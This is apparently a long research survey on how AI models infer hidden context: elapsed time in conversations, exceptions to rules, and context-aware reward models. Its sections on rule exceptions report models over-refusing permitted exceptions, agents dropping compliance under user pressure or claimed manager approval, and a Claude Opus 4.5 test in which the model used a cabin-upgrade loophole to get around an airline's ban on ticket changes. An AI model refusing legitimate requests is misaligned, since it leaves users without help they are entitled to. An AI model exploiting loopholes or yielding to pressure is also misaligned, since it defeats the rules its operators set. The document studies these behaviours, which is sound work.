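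Adding a timestamp to every message helped only a little, and no model in the expanded test scored above about 65 percent. In the 2025 version, all the models looked things up more often once they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted them to. If a model's lookup rate rises from 70 to 80 percent when people want a lookup and from 60 to 70 percent when they don't, the model has reacted to the timestamps, but its score is still 55 percent. Three of the smaller models scored lower with timestamps than without them, so their earlier above-chance scores may have come from quirks of the data.

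To test whether the models were simply bad at subtracting timestamps, Cheng and colleagues wrote the elapsed time next to each message, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with ordinary timestamps, and the few that improved gained at most 4 points.

Supplying the missing fact therefore removed only a small part of the error. The models also either did not know how quickly hotel rooms fill up and how old an answer people will accept, or did not apply what they knew. They seem to have relied partly on the number of turns in the conversation instead. When the researchers compared conversations with similar waits, models looked things up more often in those with more turns, although many turns can take only a few minutes.

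Reasoning did not help much either. In the 2025 version, Qwen3-8B scored essentially the same with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. In the expanded test, the models rarely mentioned time in their reasoning. Some concluded that they should look something up but then answered directly, or did the reverse.

Telling the models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. A longer prompt included worked examples, such as a ski resort's snow report that is still good after a few minutes but not after several hours. Such examples show the model some of how the preference depends on elapsed time. They substantially improved the scores of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but did little for most of the others.

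Further training worked better. The researchers used DPO to train five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on people's judgments from 50 scenarios. They averaged the judgments for each sample on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (look again). They then required the model to favor the preferred action by a margin of |S − 1.5|, where S is the average. The margin was 1.5 when everyone firmly agreed and close to zero when opinion was evenly divided.

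The trained models' alignment also improved substantially on the other 26 scenarios, which were not in the training data, so the models must have learned more than a list of which facts become outdated quickly. Training on people's judgments taught them something about the dependence that timestamps and reminders had not.

All these scores exclude the ambiguous samples, which made up 2,576 of the original 5,592, or 46 percent. This makes the low scores more striking, because the models failed on cases that people found clear. But the scores don't show how an assistant should handle the ambiguous ones. There the answer may depend on whether another check is worthwhile and on who is asking, since a trader about to place an order needs a fresher price than someone who is just curious.

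### Elapsed time through a separate channel

A timestamp in a conversation can get lost among other text, or a user can contradict it. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to give a language model the elapsed time without writing it in the text.

Their method converts the number of seconds into 31 values, made up of 30 sines and cosines with different periods and one logarithm. At 35 points in the network, it then changes the model's internal activations h to

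h′ = h + α(γh + β).

The elapsed time determines γ, which rescales the activations, and β, which shifts them. The strength α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Training then adjusts α. The researchers did not change the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, but trained additional parameters, about 0.3 percent of the total.

Each test question described a situation and offered four actions. For example, a saved copy of some data might stay valid for an hour, and the model had to decide whether to reuse it or fetch a new one. A fixed rule determined the right answer.

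| Model and source of the elapsed time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, no time | 37.3% |
| Original model, time in the text | 37.4% |
| Trained with the channel, correct time | 93.1% |
| Trained with the channel, time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Trained with the channel, time taken from another question | 33.2% |
| Trained with the time in the text | 98.9% |

Writing the time in the text made almost no difference to the original model, much as in TicToc. Training taught the model to use the time. The separate channel was not necessary, since training with ordinary text worked even better.

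The trained model also followed the channel when the channel was wrong. When the channel gave a time from another question that called for a different one of the four actions, the model chose that action in about 90 percent of cases. A faulty clock would therefore produce wrong decisions. When the text and the channel gave different times, the model usually followed the channel, but it had not been trained to report the conflict.

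It did fairly well on lengths of time that were not in the training data (83.8 percent), but got only 50.7 percent on questions about when a usage quota resets, a rule it had seen in training only in combination with others. A simple linear model given the time and the relevant details scored 71.4 percent on the same questions, and a program that applied the rule scored 100 percent. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks.

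The test was also easier than TicToc in that each question stated the relevant limit, such as how long the saved copy stays valid. So the model never had to work out how old a piece of information people would accept.

### Newer models and an appointment that has passed

The models Cheng and colleagues name, such as o3 and Qwen3-8B, date from 2025 or earlier. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on a related skill, working on a task for as long as the user requests. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times.

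All three could check a clock, so access to the time does not explain the differences. The results do not predict performance on TicToc, because a model can keep to a schedule without knowing how quickly hotel rooms fill up.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to TicToc. In one conversation, a user books a health check for May 6, and the assistant notes that they should fast beforehand and bring certain documents. On June 5, the user returns and asks how to spend the evening. The assistant should no longer tell them to prepare for the appointment, but it does not know whether they went.

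The researchers tested five models on invented conversations in Chinese and had other AI models judge the answers. Four of the models got at least 69 of 70 date questions right when asked directly. They also checked the clock in 157 of the 168 conversations that did not give the date. But in 42 of the 92 conversations where a model checked the clock after the appointment date, it still treated the appointment as upcoming.

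In 116 of 346 responses, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed and then advised the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. Many of these errors therefore occurred even though the model had noticed the date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 responses, Qwen3.5 in 53 of 88, hy3 in 5 of 87, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84.

When the user's message included the current date, the number of responses that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 71 to 28 out of 118. Stating that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 out of 123. In TicToc, stating the elapsed time barely helped, probably because an assistant told that "2 minutes passed" must still judge whether the information is too old, while one told that "the date has passed" has little left to work out.

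When the researchers supplied the clock reading themselves, the models made the mistake more often after a longer absence, in 18 of 93 responses after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if the user had just written them.

In 102 of the 189 responses where the assistant stated that the date had passed, it used words associated with a completed appointment. Some of these responses were hedged, but the conversation contained no evidence that the user had attended. The assistant could learn from a clock that May 6 was over, but it would have to ask the user whether they went.

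## A purchase one cent over the limit: rare exceptions to a rule

Some facts that reverse a preference are so rare that a learner's training data may not include any of them. Suppose someone is picking up groceries for a friend who wants to bake a birthday cake. The friend has said not to pay more than $10 for flour, and the cheapest flour in the store costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, even though the friend's past purchases probably include no similar case.

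The shopper can see the price, so the hidden context *z* here is the friend's reason for the limit. The friend would be glad to have the flour if they just dislike overpaying, but not if their employer refuses to reimburse any receipt over $10.

### How people and models treat small breaches

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) presented this case and nine others to 303 people in the United States and 13 language models. Each scenario states a rule and describes a breach of it, with details that vary across six versions. In this case, the price of the flour ranges from $10.01 to $25. In another, the person who wants to call an executive after hours may be a telemarketer, a doctor or the executive's child. Each participant answered yes or no to one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each version.

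| Rule | Breach | People who made an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Wait at a red light | Someone up ahead has fainted on the sidewalk | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family's income is $151 | 79.1% |
| Take back shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
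| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 0.01 miles too far away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 15 miles too far away | 9.4% |

The models usually refused, however small the breach. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The models had the relevant facts, including that the person had fainted, but they either had not learned how much such a fact should change the decision or did not apply what they had learned.

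People mostly refused less often as the breach shrank, but there were exceptions. For example, they were stricter about an essay that was half an hour late than one that was two and a half hours late. The researchers sorted the versions by how often people refused them, and this order had a correlation of 0.77 with the planned order. Each version had only about 50 answers, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

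The answers show what other people would do in the shopper's place, but a learner needs to know what the friend, the pizza chain or the welfare office would have wanted, and nobody asked them. The participants also risked nothing, whereas a real welfare counselor who ignored the income limit might lose their job. And because the participants had to answer yes or no, they couldn't choose to phone the friend.

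The newest models in the study date from 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which tested 18 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 on invented requests for help getting around a rule. In some requests, the rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it, and the models helped with only 22.7 percent of these. In others, the rule was unjust, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose it. Across both groups, the models refused 75.4 percent of requests, and 59.6 percent of those where helping required no dangerous knowledge.

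The models that helped more were not necessarily better at recognizing exceptions. Grok 4 helped with 58.0 percent of the requests where the rule did not deserve to be followed, but also with 33.5 percent of those where it did, compared with an average of 4.2 percent across all models. These requests are a harder test than the flour example because the user is asking for help against whoever made the rule.

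Newer models respond somewhat to circumstances. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models toward breaking a moral rule. The effect varied with the rule. On the paper's scale, details about relationships shifted models by an average of 0.157 for the rule against depriving someone of pleasure, but 0.045 for the rule against breaking the law.

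### Why exceptions are hard to learn from examples

Suppose an exception applies in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n random examples include none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, this must equal 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the exception applies to one purchase in 1,000, the learner needs about 3,000 examples to be reasonably sure of seeing it at least once.

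A learner usually needs to see an exception more than once. If people make careless choices 1 percent of the time, 3,000 examples contain about 30 slips and three real exceptions, and nothing in the record distinguishes them. The learner also must learn where the exception ends, since a shopper who pays $10.01 may not pay $11. At this rate, it needs about 15,700 examples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least ten exceptions.

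Exceptions can also be common as a group while each kind is rare. If there are 1,000 kinds of exception and each applies to one purchase in 100,000, then one purchase in 100 is an exception. But a learner given 3,000 examples would see only about 30 of the 1,000 kinds.

Standard training gives the learner little reason to look for rare exceptions. If the probability of an exception, p, is 0.001, a learner that always follows the rule is right 99.9 percent of the time. A mistake about the person who fainted counts the same as a mistake about one cent, so a rare case gets little weight however much depends on it, as with the low-income students who needed the college-aid notice.

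Developers can write unusual cases and ask people about them, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did, rather than wait for exceptions to turn up at random, but they can only write the cases they think of.

### Prompts, labels and explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also tried to make the models' decisions more like people's. They first told models to reason within an ethical framework, which changed the arguments more than the answers. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. When told to consider duties, it refused because the friend had given an instruction, and when told to consider virtues, it cited integrity.

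Another prompt made GPT-4o-mini work through the policy and the possible exception step by step. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which means they trained the models further on a small set of examples. The examples contained either the participants' yes-or-no answers alone (labels) or the answers with their explanations, which averaged about 18 words.

The table shows the average gap between a model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap for a model that the researchers fine-tuned on one scenario and tested on the others.

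| Model | No remedy | Step-by-step prompt | Labels | Explanations | Explanations, new scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 40.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | – | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | – | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Fine-tuning helped far more than prompting. GPT-4o improved more from 50 explanations than from 303 labels, but Gemini did slightly better with labels alone, so the abstract's claim that explanations are critical fits only GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training files, leaving labels from only four scenarios and explanations from those four plus the flour scenario.

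The results on new scenarios matter most for rare exceptions, because they suggest that a model can learn from one kind of exception how to treat another. To check whether the models had closed the gap with people simply by saying yes more often, the researchers shuffled the six versions within each scenario and recomputed the gap for every possible order. If the models had only become more lenient, the order would have made little difference. But the models matched people best when their answers were compared with people's answers to the same version, so they had learned something about which breaches people excuse.

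### Exceptions from the purpose of a rule

A person who knows why a rule exists can often recognize an exception they have never seen. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, an early test of this ability in language models. It contains 148 short stories about breaking one of three rules, and the model has to predict whether most people would allow the violation.

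One rule is against cutting in line. Of 86 people, 88 percent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5 percent would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip ahead. Another rule protects a neighbor's property, and the stories vary the damage and what a stranger offers or threatens. The researchers invented the last rule, a summer camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool, so that models could not have learned its exceptions from their training data.

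Jin and colleagues drew on a theory that people judge such cases by considering what the rule is for, whether the action defeats that purpose, and who else would gain or lose. A line, for example, exists to serve people in an orderly way that treats everyone's claim equally. Someone who waited and then received the wrong order can go back to the front because they have already waited their turn.

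The researchers turned these considerations into a series of questions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The questions raised its F1 score, which penalizes a model for neglecting either kind of answer, from 53.9 to 64.5. Accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 66.1 percent, and a program that always answered no would have reached 60.8 percent. The type of mistake changed more. Refusals of exceptions that people would allow fell from 99 percent of InstructGPT's errors to 67 percent.

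InstructGPT did worst at the step the method depends on, judging whether an action was consistent with the rule's purpose. Its F1 score on that step was 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. InstructGPT is an old model, but the result shows that a system can go through the right steps and still get the purpose wrong.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried a similar prompt on GPT-4o. The model had to state the user's goal, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the harm from obeying it with the harm from breaking it. GPT-4o then gave the expected answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 for a plain question and 15 for "Let's think step by step." Khan chose the expected answers, and a difference of three or four scenarios is weak evidence.

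### A preference nobody has shown

People have purposes, just as rules do. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, doesn't want one there tonight. The inference combines something almost everyone values, such as health, with the belief that scorpions threaten it.

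People care about far more outcomes than they can ever reveal through their actions. De Font-Reaulx calls this general difficulty the value generalization problem. Data from other people sometimes helps, as when a music service predicts that a listener will like an unfamiliar band. This works less well for very personal situations, and it can't work for events that have never happened to anyone.

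The proposed solution is to infer values from other values, because people want many things for the sake of something else. Write o for an outcome, r(o) for its value in itself, and x₁ to xₙ for the other outcomes that it affects. The total value of o to the person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, xᵢ) over all the xᵢ.

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not occur, using the person's own probabilities. For example, suppose catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks a vaccination would lower her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, so its impact is −4 − (−10) = +6. If a sore arm from the shot is worth −1, the vaccination is worth +5 to her. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to get the shot.

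The same formula applies to the scorpion. If a sting is worth −200 and a scorpion in the room raises the chance of one from 0 to 5 percent, the scorpion is worth −10 before counting fear or disgust. The learner can work this out from an estimate of how bad a sting is and how likely the person thinks one is, without examples of people avoiding scorpions.

A learner that records only how much Miriam values each outcome loses this information. It may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated and book her another shot after she is already immune. Her preference for the shot is non-basic in Sen's terms, and the formula states which beliefs and other values that preference depends on.

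De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. The learner also has to start from values that do not serve any further value, and find those from behavior or from what people say. The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they do so only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

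### When the inferred reason is wrong

In some of Jin and colleagues' stories, the summer camp bans cannonballing to keep splashes off the children's art, and in others it does so to spare the art class the noise. Suppose a small child makes a big splash but hardly any sound. If the rule is meant to prevent noise, she has a good claim to an exception. When the story said that the rule protected the art, only 32 percent of people would let her jump. In that case, a learner that wrongly guessed the rule was about noise would let her jump and ruin the art.

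Ordinary records wouldn't correct the guess. Most cannonballs are both wet and loud, so the camp would forbid them under either reason. The two reasons lead to different decisions only in unusual cases like this child's, and if those make up one cannonball in 1,000, the learner again needs about 3,000 examples to see one. Inferring exceptions from reasons therefore saves data only if the learner gets the reasons from somewhere else, such as general knowledge or a sentence from the camp director.

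The scorpion is an easy case because people don't want it in the room, whether they fear pain, illness or a sleepless night. The flour is nearly as easy. A shopper who set the limit out of thrift, from a rough budget or by guessing the usual price would accept an extra cent, and only something like the employer's reimbursement rule would forbid it. A learner can be more confident about an exception when every plausible reason for the rule supports it than when only some do.

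The stakes matter too. Suppose that buying the flour leaves the friend 20 units better off if the limit is a rough budget, but 10 units worse off if it is strict. Buying is better on average if the chance of a rough budget is above 1 in 3. But if the possible gain is 1 unit and the possible loss is 1,000, the learner should be more than 99.9 percent sure that the limit is a rough budget before buying.

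Khan's prompt "failed" only one scenario, which was of this kind. A user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes during maintenance. Khan had marked complying as the right answer, but GPT-4o classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan later decided that refusing was the better answer.

A learner can also misread a rule by taking its wording as a complete statement of its purpose. In a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, an airline's policy banned changes to basic economy tickets but let passengers change cabin class. The model found that it could move a customer to a higher cabin, where the ban no longer applied, and then change the flight. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model stopped doing this when the policy included a sentence saying that the intent was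 to prevent any route to a change. The test had been scored as if this purpose were obvious.

Penalties can also mislead a model about a rule's purpose, because a fine can look like a price even though lawmakers usually mean it as a deterrent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required certified suppliers, who cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement. When the prompt added that inspections were unlikely and the fine was small, the model complied just 34 percent of the time. The paper compares this to a study of daycare centers, where parents collected their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine.

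### The case for following the rule

A strict assistant has advantages that single yes-or-no scenarios do not measure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists several benefits of clear rules. They make the model's behavior more predictable and violations easier to spot, they don't require people to trust the model's good sense, and they make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly.

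Predictability conflicts with the way DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured success. About 40 percent of people would refuse to deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the area, so a model could match them perfectly by refusing at random 40 percent of the time. A customer at that address would then get a pizza only on some evenings. With randomness switched off, the fine-tuned models generally gave the same answer every time. This is fairer to that customer but no longer matches the spread of human opinion.

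Consistency also protects people who attract little sympathy. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that the AI disregarded sympathy, while sympathy influenced the human judges at the margins (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). An unpopular defendant might prefer the AI. Posner was less sure, remarking that law students also apply rules rigidly but few people would want them as judges.

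The argument from accountability is that a breach is easier to recognize when a rule has no exceptions. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines that Anthropic catches Claude lying. A model trained to use its judgment can always offer a complicated justification, and some of the staff may accept it. If the model had been trained simply to obey, everyone could agree that it had crossed a line and that something was wrong with the training. Similarly, an auditor reviewing a shopper's company card can check a $10 limit at a glance, but would have to investigate every receipt if the rule were "no more than $10 unless there's a good reason."

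Manipulation is a greater danger when real exceptions are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 deserves an exception and another ten in 1,000 falsely claim to. Then only one claim in 11 is genuine, and an assistant that believes them all will usually be wrong. False claims may also become more common once people learn that they work. Even allowing the extra cent could be abused on a large scale. If millions of shopping agents were known to accept prices 2 percent over their limits, sellers could raise their prices to match.

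Okamoto and colleagues found that this kind of weakness was widespread. On the basic versions of their test, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Compliance fell sharply when a user pleaded urgency or a manager gave permission to ignore the regulation. An explicit instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked helped every model, but eight of the twelve still complied significantly less under time pressure. A model that is strict in a calm scenario about flour may therefore still break a rule when someone pressures it.

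Askell and colleagues still prefer judgment to rules in most situations, because situations often arise that a rule was not written for, and following it then can defeat its purpose. They also worry about the side effects of training a model on unexplained rules. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, says that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it in new situations. But Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions. They think firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable, or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate it.

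The case for an exception also depends heavily on whether anyone can check the fact behind it. The price tag shows that the flour costs $10.01, and in the university admissions scenario, a doctor's note confirmed that the applicant had been ill on the day of the test. But anyone can type "my manager approved this," whether or not it is true, so an assistant can be flexible about the flour and still refuse to act on that message alone.

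## The pineapple pizza essay: reward models that are told the context

The camp director in the cannonball example could have settled the small child's case with one sentence explaining the ban's purpose. A reward model can take such a sentence as input, along with the request and the answer it scores. Pitis and colleagues studied this design using requests whose best answer depends on something the user left out.

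A user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft covers vitamin C, dietary fiber and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. A student in a nutrition class needs the first draft, while a student preparing for a business competition needs the second. The hidden context *z* is the assignment, which the request doesn't mention.

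A reward model that isn't shown the assignment has to rank the drafts the same way for both students, and distributional preference learning could only flag that something is missing. Pitis and colleagues instead have the system first work out the context and then judge the drafts in that context.

### Splitting the error in two

Let Δ(z) be how much more the first draft is worth than the second in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the request. The difference in expected utility between the drafts is

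Δ = Σ p(z)Δ(z),

where Σ means adding up over all the contexts. The reward model has its own estimates, q(z) for the probabilities and D(z) for the differences, which give D = Σ q(z)D(z). An ordinary reward model never calculates q(z), but the analysis treats its score as if it did.

The model's error is Δ − D. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)D(z) splits it into two parts:

Δ − D = Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z)[p(z) − q(z)].

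The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|.

The first term is the error in judging the drafts when the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, and it counts for more when the model sees a large difference between the drafts. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Nutrition class | Business competition |
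| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| True advantage of the first draft | +2 | −2 |
| Model's estimate of the advantage | +1.5 | −2 |

The first draft is better by 0.4 on average, but the model scores it 0.6 lower than the second, an error of 1. Judging accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of this error, and guessing accounts for 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The two terms add up to the error here, but in other cases the errors partly cancel and the total error is below the bound.

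Often there is one true context c, and the model commits to a single guess g. The bound then becomes

|Δ − D| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|.

If the student is in the nutrition class and the model guesses the competition, the bound is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4. A wrong guess adds nothing to the bound when the model would give the same verdict in both contexts, for example because one draft is full of spelling mistakes. The general version is less exact because it takes absolute values before adding, so a wrong guess can increase the bound even when every context gives the same verdict.

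### From no context to a context that names the winner

The bound holds however finely a developer divides up the contexts. If the developer makes no distinctions at all, there is no context to guess, so the second term is zero and all the error comes from judging an ambiguous comparison directly.

At the other extreme, the context reads "The preferred response is the first draft." Judging is then trivial and the first term is zero. But a system could guess this context only if it already knew the right answer, so guessing the context is as hard as producing the answer.

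Useful contexts lie between these extremes. "This is for a nutrition class" leaves the reward model some judging to do, but the student can supply it in six words, and it also helps with later requests about the same assignment. The trade-off affects what data to collect. If a reward model judges well once it has the context, a developer may gain more by paying people to describe contexts than to rank more drafts. Pitis and colleagues suspect this would also need less data, because a request probably has fewer relevant contexts than possible answers.

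One of their experiments shows how much accuracy depends on the guessed context. They took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, which come with no stated context, and had GPT-4 suggest a context from the question and the two answers. This raised the accuracy of their best small reward model only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent. Context written with that knowledge comes close to naming the winner, so a system that doesn't yet know the winner may not be able to produce context as useful.

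In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated guessing from judging more directly. They collected 1,147 difficult comparisons, and experts wrote criteria for each from the request alone. AI judges then compared the answers using no criteria, criteria they had written themselves, or the experts' criteria. GPT-5.1 got 51.5, 54.6 and 82.9 percent right, respectively, and Gemini 3 Pro got 57.3, 60.4 and 82.5 percent. Across seven judges, the experts' criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the judges' own. Generating more sets of criteria did not close the gap.

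These percentages suggest that guessing the criteria was the larger problem, though they are not the two terms of the bound, which measures differences in score. Even with the experts' criteria, the best judges got about 15 percent of comparisons wrong, partly because they applied the criteria badly and partly because some comparisons have no clear answer. The researchers favored comparisons in which the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was longer, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary ones.

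In one comparison, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The experts' criteria favored an answer that asked for the rate. A model wrote its own criteria to check the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 percent.

Thinking of the right criteria may be easier than choosing among them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol propose criteria for four legal review tasks. The full lists covered 87.6 percent of the criteria that senior professionals had written, but the 60 highest-ranked proposals covered only 34.9 percent. A perfect choice of 60 would have covered all 87.6 percent. The ranking favored criteria that resembled many others on the list, so a better ranking might close much of the gap. With the pineapple pizza essay, it is likewise easier to think of nutrition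 and business as possible angles than to know which one the student needs.

Past preferences can help with choosing the criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to describe what distinguished the better answer from the worse one in each of many pairs. They then trained a small network to select six of these criteria for each new request, concentrating the training on pairs that the system still got wrong or barely got right. On RubricBench, this raised one judge's accuracy from 59.0 percent with its own criteria to 82.8 percent, almost as high as with the experts' criteria (83.1 percent).

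Some of RubricBench's comparisons come from the collection that Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the habits of that collection's raters. The system also chooses criteria from the request alone, so it would choose the same ones for both pineapple essays. Past raters can show what people usually want from such an essay, but they can't show which assignment this student has.

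### Building comparisons that reverse

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues needed comparisons that no model could get right without the context. An existing data set, Preference Bench, was unsuitable because the better answer was usually obvious even without the context. GPT-4 Turbo got 85.4 percent right without the context and 86.0 percent with it.

They therefore built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data sets. Every pair of answers appears with two contexts that favor different answers. A model that ignores the context picks the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once.

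The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the data, starting with 42,000 requests that had no single correct answer. For each request, they gave it six categories from a list of 40, such as humor or scientific rigor, and it wrote two specific criteria and an answer to suit each. The instructions ruled out direct opposites, such as brevity and detail, and required criteria that reasonable people might use. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo review its proposals, warning it that most were invalid, and about 32,000 remained.

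Next, it turned each criterion into a scenario, a description of up to 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. One criterion for the pineapple essay is that it "Incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data." Its scenario describes a high school student whose nutrition teacher has rigorous standards. After another review, the researchers dropped every pair that was missing either half. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, or 22,334 combinations of a request, a context and a preferred answer in total.

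The researchers checked 100 criteria comparisons and 100 scenario comparisons without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97 percent of the labels for criteria and 95 percent for scenarios. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 94 and 91 percent. The researchers had also designed the data set, so outsiders might agree less often.

### Accuracy with the context supplied

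Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, to use context. They trained it on both kinds of RPR comparison and on 13,333 ordinary comparisons, to which they attached generic contexts such as "The Assistant is a state-of-the-art chatbot." They called the result a context-aware reward model, or CARM.

Without the context, every model scored between 49 and 53 percent on the RPR test. The table gives accuracy with the context. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, another research group's set of comparisons in which the right answer also depends on the context.

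| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

These results date from 2024 and the models are now old, but they showed that a small model could learn to judge in context better than much larger ones. Scenarios were harder than criteria, as the trade-off predicts, because the model has to infer what a nutrition teacher would want.

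GPT-4 Turbo's scores understate what it could do, because it gave each answer a separate whole-number score and the researchers broke ties at random. CARM had an advantage on the RPR test because it was trained on data from the same source, which may be why it agreed with the labels slightly more often than people did. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer comparison, and CARM scored 10.8 points higher on it than the model it started from.

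*RewardAnything* (2025) generalized the design to reward models that take any written principle as an input, including several criteria in order of priority.

### Nonsense and reversed instructions

A model can do well on RPR and still ignore a context that conflicts with how it usually judges answers. Pitis and colleagues tested this with two strange instructions. The first described a game of nonsense in which ratings should be random, so a model that followed it would agree with the original labels about 50 percent of the time. The second asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers highly, so lower agreement was better. The table shows how often each model agreed with the original labels on Preference Bench.

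| Model | No added instruction | Nonsense | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

The reversed instruction barely changed the smaller Llama model's choices. Prometheus-2, which was trained to score answers by stated criteria, still preferred the good answer 71 percent of the time. CARM did much better, with a score of 29.3 percent, but reversing all its usual choices would have brought that down to 8.7 percent. On the Chatbot Arena votes, CARM agreed with the original labels 51.8 percent of the time under the reversed instruction, so training on reversals carried over only partly.

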